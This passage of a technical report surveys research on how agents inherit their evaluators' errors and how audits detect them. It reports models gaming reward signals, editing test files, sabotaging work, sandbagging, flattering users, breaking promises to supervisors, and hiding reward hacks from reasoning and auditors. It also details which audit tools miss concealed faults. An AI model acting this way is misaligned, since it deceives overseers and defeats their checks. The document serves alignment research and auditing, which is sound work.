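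Overcorrection may occur because the developers subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction would help. Or the feature may have carried real information, as length does when a longer answer explains more, and then even a weak correction can do harm. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several correction strengths to distinguish the two causes.

Under these definitions, a change in either direction counts as contamination. If a length correction also made an agent less overconfident, the result would appear in the table as contaminated, although most developers would welcome the change.

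### Why scores on a fixed audit set cannot separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, substitution and overcorrection can produce identical results on a fixed audit distribution. The proof describes an answer by three numbers, its quality $q$, length $\ell$ and confidence $s$. The evaluator's score is $r = q + \ell + s$, and the correction removes length, leaving $r' = q + s$. In the audit set, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed.

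Now suppose the starting agent's answers are also normally distributed, with the same averages and variances as the audit set, but length may be correlated with confidence ($\rho_{\ell s}$) and with quality ($\rho_{\ell q}$). Assume that quality and confidence are uncorrelated.

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. For a normal distribution, this shifts the average of each feature in proportion to its total covariance with the score. The results for the two agents are:

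| | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator | Effect of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | $(1+\rho_{\ell q})/\beta$ | $1/\beta$ | $-\rho_{\ell q}/\beta$ |
| Average confidence | $(1+\rho_{\ell s})/\beta$ | $1/\beta$ | $-\rho_{\ell s}/\beta$ |

The original evaluator pushes the agent towards longer answers, which also changes whatever correlates with length in the agent's answers. Removing that push reverses these side effects, so quality rises if the agent's longer answers tended to be worse and falls if they tended to be better.

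Four starting agents then give four outcomes, with $\beta = 1$:

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

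(The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls. The negative correlation here matches the case in which hedges make answers longer.)

The audit set, the evaluator, the correction and the true quality of every audit answer are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them is also the same, including ranking accuracy and the remaining correlation with length. Unlike the developer in Afrin and Shihab's proof, the developer in this proof knows the true quality of every audit answer exactly. But the audit answers contain no information about which features occur together in the agent's own answers.

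The proof requires the audit distribution to differ from the distribution of the starting agent's answers. If the audit set consists of the starting agent's answers, a developer who knows $\beta$ can reweight them by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what training will produce. This works poorly when training favours answers that the starting agent rarely gives, because a few answers could determine the estimate.

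Tests that use only rankings also cannot detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. A correction that also changes the scale can therefore change the trained agent without affecting ranking accuracy.

A second theorem shows that developers can distinguish the outcomes if they measure target quality and the other spurious features on the outputs of both trained agents. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure. Developers still need an anchor for target quality on the new outputs, and the result covers only the features they thought to track. Because the theorem compares averages, it also misses changes that leave a feature's average the same.

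Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the corrected evaluator with best-of-K selection or a short training run, on at least two starting models. They advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### Published corrections under selection

The same group tried two published length corrections on five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores vary with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

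But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correction often overshot. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation within prompts went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. On school mathematics problems, the four newer reward models preferred long answers more strongly after the correction than before.

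The length-adjusted win rates of the selected answers fell slightly for two of the five reward models and rose slightly for two others. One reward model's picks on the mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% correct.

The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removes that direction. It improved the AlpacaEval selections for four reward models and made them worse for one. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, and they tested the competing method at a single untuned setting, so the comparison may favour their own method. The mismatch between the correlation across all prompts and the correlation within a prompt doesn't depend on which method is better.

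Developers can also overcorrect while building the reward model. Fein and colleagues found that several recent models penalise length after their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for it. These models were less likely to choose a correct solution over a wrong one when the correct solution was long.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning:

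- Five show target quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests just described.
- Twelve report that quality improved on the trained or selected outputs, but they don't report enough about other spurious features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen do not measure the change in quality on those outputs.

None of these experiments provides enough evidence of success as the table defines it, and none measured the trained agent's confidence. Many of the corrections may still work. Twelve improved quality, but it is unknown whether the agent also acquired another fault that the quality measure didn't capture.

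### Retraining the evaluator each round

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the trained agent's answers, retrain the evaluator and train the agent again, so that the evaluator's training data includes the policy-induced distribution. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process, with eight random seeds for nearly every method. The gold model was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the agent had 410 million, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million.

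After one round, agents that had drifted far from the starting model (a KL divergence above about 200) had negative gold scores. After four rounds, the best method kept the gold score positive at that distance. It trained each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the agent from the original model each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

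Restarting the agent mattered because agents that had exploited an early proxy were hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's agent, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, despite better evaluators in those rounds.

Retraining can correct errors that the labels reveal. In this simulation the gold model both supplied the labels and measured the result, so the experiment could not show what happens to errors in the labels. If human labellers approve a kind of wrong answer, each round of retraining would train the new evaluator to approve it too. The gold model was also about 100 times the size of the smaller proxies. Developers who use a language model as the labeller may not have one that much stronger than their evaluator.

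### Correcting scores for known error rates

If developers know how often an evaluator is wrong, they can adjust its scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer. The evaluator, a model that reads images and text, judges from the final screenshot whether the agent has completed the task.

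Let $v$ be the verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject), $f$ the share of failures that the evaluator accepts and $m$ the share of successes that it rejects. The average verdict is $1-m$ for a success and $f$ for a failure. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{v-f}{1-f-m},$$

which averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures. With $f = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, an accepted task earns about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14.

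Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the rates on separate tasks with known outcomes. They then trained an agent for each operating system and tested it on a public benchmark.

| Success rate | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Trained on raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Trained on corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 percentage points on average. The reason for the gain is unclear, since with fixed error rates the correction only shifts and rescales the reward. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this doesn't affect the average direction of this kind of training, although it can affect stability. If $f$ and $m$ are the same for every task and every agent, an agent that succeeds more often also gets more acceptances, even without the correction. The gain may therefore come from the size of the training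 updates, or partly from chance, as the results have no error bars.

The formula uses one value of $f$ for every failure, so it assumes fixed rates. Optimisation pressure undermines this assumption by making the failures the evaluator accepts more common. Sumyk and Kosovan note that the error rates may also shift as the agent improves and reaches different screens.

The worked example at the start of this report shows how large the resulting error can be. Its evaluator accepted 10% of wrong answers before training and 90% afterwards, and the final pass rate was 98%. Using the old 10% rate in the formula gives an estimated accuracy of $(0.98-0.1)/0.9$, or 98%, but true accuracy was 80%. The new rate gives the correct value, $(0.98-0.9)/0.1 = 0.8$. In Zhou's experiment with a real model that judged its own answers, the old rate would have given an estimate of about 83% when true accuracy was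 near 20%.

Developers could re-estimate the rates on the current agent's outputs, but they would need new anchor labels as training proceeds, and more of them as the evaluator gets worse. If the denominator falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the same uncertainty in the pass rate produces nine times as much uncertainty in the estimated accuracy, and developers would need about 80 times as many checked answers to compensate.

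## Experiments that plant a misalignment or change what the agent believes about its grader

Developers can use an answer key to count how many wrong answers an evaluator accepted on a set of mathematics problems, but they have no such key for misalignment. When an audit of an agent finds nothing, they can't tell whether the agent has no fault or the audit missed it. Researchers get around this by training a known fault into a model, often called a model organism, and counting how often auditors who don't know what the fault is fail to find it.

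### A model taught its grader's mistakes

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted a fault closely related to a shared error. Their model does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it has information that users wouldn't want it. They built it from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

1. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate, and they penalise answers that advise seeing a doctor.
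2. They trained Haiku further on AI-written abstracts, memos and chat logs about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered these errors. Afterwards the model exploited the errors about as rarely as the original Haiku did.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that really had those 47. They removed any demonstration in which one of the other five could have applied.
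4. They trained it to hide what it was doing. One of the 47 errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to being influenced by reward-model errors. The reinforcement learning also included questions designed to extract the secret.

This training could have taught the model only 47 separate habits. To check whether it had, Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited each error when it had the opportunity. The rate also rose for the five held-out errors, which training had never rewarded.

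In a second test, they gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered reward-model error, such as overrating answers that contain code blocks. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer included a needless code block. To rule out the possibility that the model would follow any preference it read about, they ran the same test with articles about the preferences of four other groups, including mathematicians. The trained model responded more to the preferences of reward models than to those of the other groups, while the original Haiku did not. Models trained without the documents in step 2 exploited unfamiliar errors much less, so the information in the documents caused the behaviour.

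An evaluator with these errors would give the model high scores, and a single-layer test based on that evaluator would find nothing wrong.

### Four teams, three successes

Four teams then audited the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to explain how one odd behaviour (ending poems with lines about the poem itself) exploited known reward-model errors, and name more than 90% of those errors.

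| Access | Main route | Researcher-hours to the key discovery | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | Yes |
| Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and prefilled answers | 31 | Yes |
| Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 10 | Yes |
| Conversation with the model only | None succeeded | More than 70 | No |

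A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activations into many features. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. The fastest auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that activated. One of them activated most strongly on the documents about the Oxford study, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the pretraining data the team had received.

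The team without sparse autoencoders wrote the opening of the model's answer, phrased as the model's private notes about what not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Several referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a fictional person's name happened to turn up one of the documents.

The team without access to the training data identified fewer than 15% of the model's planted behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour directly.

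Marks and colleagues later found that the fastest team hadn't needed a sparse autoencoder. When they used a small separate model to search for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, one of the planted documents ranked 20th. The autoencoder worked better when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, where the search usually failed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had AI agents play the same game and found that both interpretability tools and this kind of search were key to winning.

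All three successful teams succeeded by finding documents that described the errors in plain words. A real shared error may not be described in any document. For example, the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained came to overrate lists without anyone writing that they should. The game also can't show exactly how much access matters, because the unsuccessful team, whose members came from outside Anthropic, differed from the others in more than access.

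### The same objective in another model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used the original documents but replaced the later stages with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The new model also exploited errors held out of its training.

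The Llama model was harder to question than the model in the original study. Marks and colleagues could get information about the errors from the original model by having it write the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of attempts) or complete a text about "the assistant" (11.4%). After concealment training, both methods almost always failed on the Llama model. Automated questioning also failed, even when the questioner already knew the errors.

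One feature of a sparse autoencoder was active both when the model exploited an error and when it processed the planted documents. The autoencoder predated the replication and had not been trained on the planted material, so developers might not need to train a new one for every audit. But in the original Llama, the same feature is active mainly on technical text. The researchers didn't run a blind game, and they don't know whether an auditor would have recognised what the feature meant.

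In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama, then trained one set of additional weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. With these weights attached, the replicated model described 16 of its 52 behaviours over 100 questions, compared with two without them. None of its answers stated that it was pursuing reward-model scores. A developer who trained away those 16 behaviours would probably leave the objective that produced them in place.

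### Detection rates by tool

A single planted objective can't give a general miss rate, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and hard-coding the expected results of software tests. Each behaviour was planted either with documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it, and each method was combined with two kinds of concealment training.

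An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or writing the user's turn, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
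| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |

Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. The scoring is also lenient, since nine wrong guesses are not penalised. A real audit that raised nine false alarms for each true one would take a lot of work to follow up.

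Success in finding the behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Text completion with a second model found it in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs when the target had learned it from documents and, by implication, in about 31% when the target had learned it from conversations. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of planting and concealment and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

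Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. On a model that hard-codes test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. Steering models towards honesty made them claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

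The rates also depend on how well the tool is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved form of honesty steering found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool. It reports no results for the harder models trained on conversations. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on all 56 models and reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. AuditBench reports 58% for its best tool, so the adapter's lead may be small.

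Failing to find a planted behaviour also counts as a miss only if the model actually shows that behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller Qwen model. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. The detection rates above come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

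### Testing a developer's own audit

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

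The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left these cases out, and they were hard to see in the averages among many minor oddities. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The task was difficult partly because the harmless versions misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs without the human's help if the released model had been the baseline.

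Catching three saboteurs out of three is weak evidence about the miss rate, because an audit that misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row one time in 20. These saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal themselves, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage.

Concealed faults are harder to detect. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planted sandbagging (performing below one's ability in tests) in models and had auditors try ten ways of detecting it. Shenoy and colleagues say that none of the ten reliably identified the sandbagging models. Their own adapter made these models report some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, but it also did so in 15.8% of answers from similar models that don't sandbag, so a single report is weak evidence of sandbagging.

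### Whether planted faults are easier to find than natural ones

Developers plant most faults with a short period of training on one narrow subject, while a natural fault develops over a long and varied training run. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. If so, detection rates on planted faults overstate how often natural faults would be detected. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours helps with natural ones.

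In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours, such as favouring Italian food, in two language models with about a billion parameters each. They planted each behaviour in several ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the behaviour from activations on unrelated prompts.

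One detection method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average across the directly trained versions. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers had built the behaviour into the model's ordinary preference training, and 16.3% in fresh models trained on answers written by some of the versions.

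This supports the objection, at least for small models and methods that read activations. An agent that picks up an error from an evaluator's scores learns it from its own ordinary answers, spread over a broad training run. It therefore resembles the versions that were hard to detect more than a model trained on thousands of documents about one subject. But mixing in unrelated training data did not consistently make faults harder to find, so diluting the planted material isn't enough to make a test realistic.

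Planting can also make a fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that the planting had damaged them: their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. When Wang and colleagues replanted the same rules more gently, the models whose general ability recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words. Across 19 of the *Lottery* models, the tool's success had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. These are correlations for one tool, but they mean that when a tool fails on a damaged model, the cause may be the damage rather than a weakness in the tool.

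Concealment training can also make planted faults harder to detect than natural ones. If an agent overrates long answers because its evaluator does, it has not been trained to deny this, so a developer might learn of the habit by asking the agent, provided the agent has any information about it.

A detection rate therefore applies to a particular kind of fault planted in a particular way. The objection weakens a good result more than a bad one, because auditors who miss faults planted with narrow training have little reason to expect to do better on faults that leave fainter traces.

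### Changing what the agent believes about its grader

Planting a misalignment in one model can't show whether a model without a planted misalignment works for its grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to measure this. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a judge in a test or a monitor in deployment.

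As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and an aligned agent act alike. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator believes, also looks aligned under this condition. To tell a reward-seeker from an aligned agent, Højmark and colleagues make the agent believe that its grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

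The researchers first choose a harmless coding choice, such as whether the model builds a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a loop. They then train two copies of the model, each on thousands of AI-written articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks.

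Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often feature $f$ appears when the documents say that the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the user has −100, and one that ignores both has zero. The researchers use log-odds instead of percentages when averaging over several features, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

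The design removes several rival explanations:

- **The model is serving the user.** If the documents described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might infer that users share it. This happened in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favours comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began writing comprehensions. Setting the grader against the user blocks the inference.
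- **The documents made the feature familiar.** Both copies read similar amounts about both styles, so a general push towards either one cancels in the subtraction.
- **The model is imitating.** The documents describe what each party prefers and never show an AI acting on it.
- **The model has spotted a test.** Some models treated a grader preference stated in the prompt as a trap. Here the prompt doesn't mention the preference, so it offers less to recognise.
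- **The model obeys any authority more than it used to.** The researchers also set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, which shows whether a change is specific to the grader.

The documents about the grader might still be more convincing than those about the user. That could inflate the gap at any one stage of training, but it can't easily explain why the gap grows between two stages when the same documents are used at both. The extra training might also change the models in other ways, and the researchers did not test broadly for such changes.

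### Results by model and training stage

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please. On three longer sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and training had still moved the gap towards the user.

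They then measured four stages of a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest stages, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short tasks and on a task about promises, but uncertain on two other sets.

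The promise task also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Model | Behaviour | Grader rewards it | Grader rewards the opposite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
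| o3, early stage | Breaks the promise | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| o3, late stage | Breaks the promise | 87% | 9% | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | Uses comprehensions | | | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | Uses comprehensions | | | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Uses comprehensions | | | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | Uses comprehensions | | | 15 points |

(The gaps for comprehensions are averages over three opponents: users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.)

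The late stage of o3 broke its promise almost as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. Only reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much. This is consistent with the model having already learned in training that finishing tasks is rewarded. The model showed the same pattern in a second task, where it could falsify reports to regulators.

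The models trained to cheat came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their training rewarded any code that passed its tests, and both learned to edit the test files. The documents did not mention this trick, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned to satisfy graders in general. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss model learned to cheat more strongly than the Kimi model, which matches the sizes of the gaps.

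A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a direct example. A user asked a late stage of o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

All the o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and from stages before any safety training. They show that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not how much of it remains in a released model.

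### What each design can find

Planting a misalignment shows how often auditors find a known kind of fault, but not whether an untampered model has one. Changing what the agent believes about its grader can reveal a motive that nobody planted. However, this method covers only one motive, and researchers know how often it misses that motive only from the few models whose motives they had set.

Experiments that plant a misalignment and experiments that change the agent's beliefs also rely on each other. Marks and colleagues used a simple belief change to confirm that the model had learned their planted objective. They told it in the prompt about a new reward-model error and watched its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues needed planted motives to test whether their measurement worked.

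An agent can also share its evaluator's errors without seeking reward. Suppose an evaluator overrates long answers and has trained an agent to write them. The agent may have learned to write long answers out of habit, without reference to any grader. One copy of the agent reads that the grader rewards long answers, another reads that it rewards short ones, and both write long answers 90% of the time. The gap between the copies is zero even though the agent and the evaluator share the error.

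Yue and Vance trained a model against an over-strict judge, and the model stopped naming the capitals of former states. This may be a real case. An error inherited from pretraining would be even less likely to depend on the model's beliefs about a grader, because the model learned it before any grader scored its work.

A gap of zero can also mean that the method failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. In some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had read, even though they could repeat it when asked. They write that a null result on a new model could reflect either an absence of reward-seeking or a poor set-up. Developers could reduce this doubt by checking that the model recalls the documents during the task. They could also use the same documents on a related model already known to seek reward, though neither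 check would detect a habit that the agent and evaluator share.

A large gap doesn't prove that the agent and its current evaluator share an error. A reward-seeker with an accurate grader gives good answers as long as it believes the grader is scoring them.

Whatever the agent's motive, developers have to compare its outputs with an anchor to find a habit it shares with the evaluator. They could also plant such habits to see whether auditors notice them. Marks and colleagues nearly built a suitable model when they repeated their training without the documents about reward-model errors, but the four auditing teams examined only the version trained on the documents.

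## Incidents in deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers either planted a fault or set out to provoke one. Developers' accounts show that an agent can also learn an evaluator's errors during ordinary training. These accounts record which check found the problem. Two of the four cases below reached the public through ChatGPT. The third happened in a small Google training run that was not part of any product, and the fourth is an investigation in which people had to rely on AI models to read most of the evidence.

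### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This signal and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

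OpenAI does not explain how it turned ratings into rewards. No user has rated the new answers a model writes during training, so presumably a learned evaluator trained on past ratings scored them.

**What the agent learned.** The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

**Which checks passed.** OpenAI ran several checks before the launch.

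| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users (A/B test) | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
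| Expert testers | Impressions from long conversations with the model | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |

The offline evaluations and the user trial missed the fault for different reasons. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In the user trial, sycophancy improved the results, because the trial counted the same kind of rating that the new reward was based on. An agent trained to earn thumbs-ups is likely to earn them in a trial too, so the reward and the trial shared an error. A larger trial would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

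Before the launch, only the expert testers noticed anything wrong, and they did not identify the fault as sycophancy. OpenAI had not asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good results from the evaluations and the trial and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

After the launch, OpenAI found the problem by monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. This feedback helped reveal a problem that users' ratings had probably helped cause. Complaints may include details that counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings omit, but OpenAI does not say which signals were decisive.

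The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Creature metaphors in the GPT-5 series

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which came with instructions to be playful, and OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage that style in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the signal also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problem without those words. This figure doesn't measure how much higher they scored.

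**What the agent learned.** After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, responses with that personality therefore mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as responses without it.

OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to responses without it, which accounted for the other third of the mentions. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions during training.

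Reused training data can strengthen such a habit. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that models wrote earlier, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The next model could thus inherit an error that a reward had taught a previous one. OpenAI notes that the same outputs can end up in preference data. A reward model trained on that data could learn to favour mentions of creatures, and the new agent and its evaluator would share the error from the start.

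No evaluation score fell sharply and no training metric spiked. Reading individual answers would not have helped much either, because a single use of the word "goblin" is harmless. The problem was how often the word appeared across many answers.

OpenAI began examining GPT-5.1's verbal habits after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the count. Their use had clearly risen, but the increase did not seem alarming. When creature words appeared much more often in GPT-5.4's outputs, OpenAI broke the counts down by personality. It then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the words with outputs that did not.

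A word count is a good check for this kind of fault because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, but someone has to suspect the right word first. Further searching identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other affected words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality about four months later, in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. So OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of creatures unless it is clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

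The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but incomplete. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the personality, but they would also have fallen if the playful instructions alone had produced them. The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the faulty reward. Yue and Vance could do this with small models by changing twelve verdicts, but OpenAI does not report such a run.

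### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could reduce the penalty by reward hacking less or by writing about it less.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that over the training run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

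Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features. For every 100 hacks at the start, the counts would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The total number of hacks rose by a quarter, but the number mentioned in the reasoning fell by about 10%, and the count of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. A developer who relied on either of the last two measures would have mistaken a worse model for a better one. This pattern resembles the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe, since pressure on one visible feature left the underlying fault in place.

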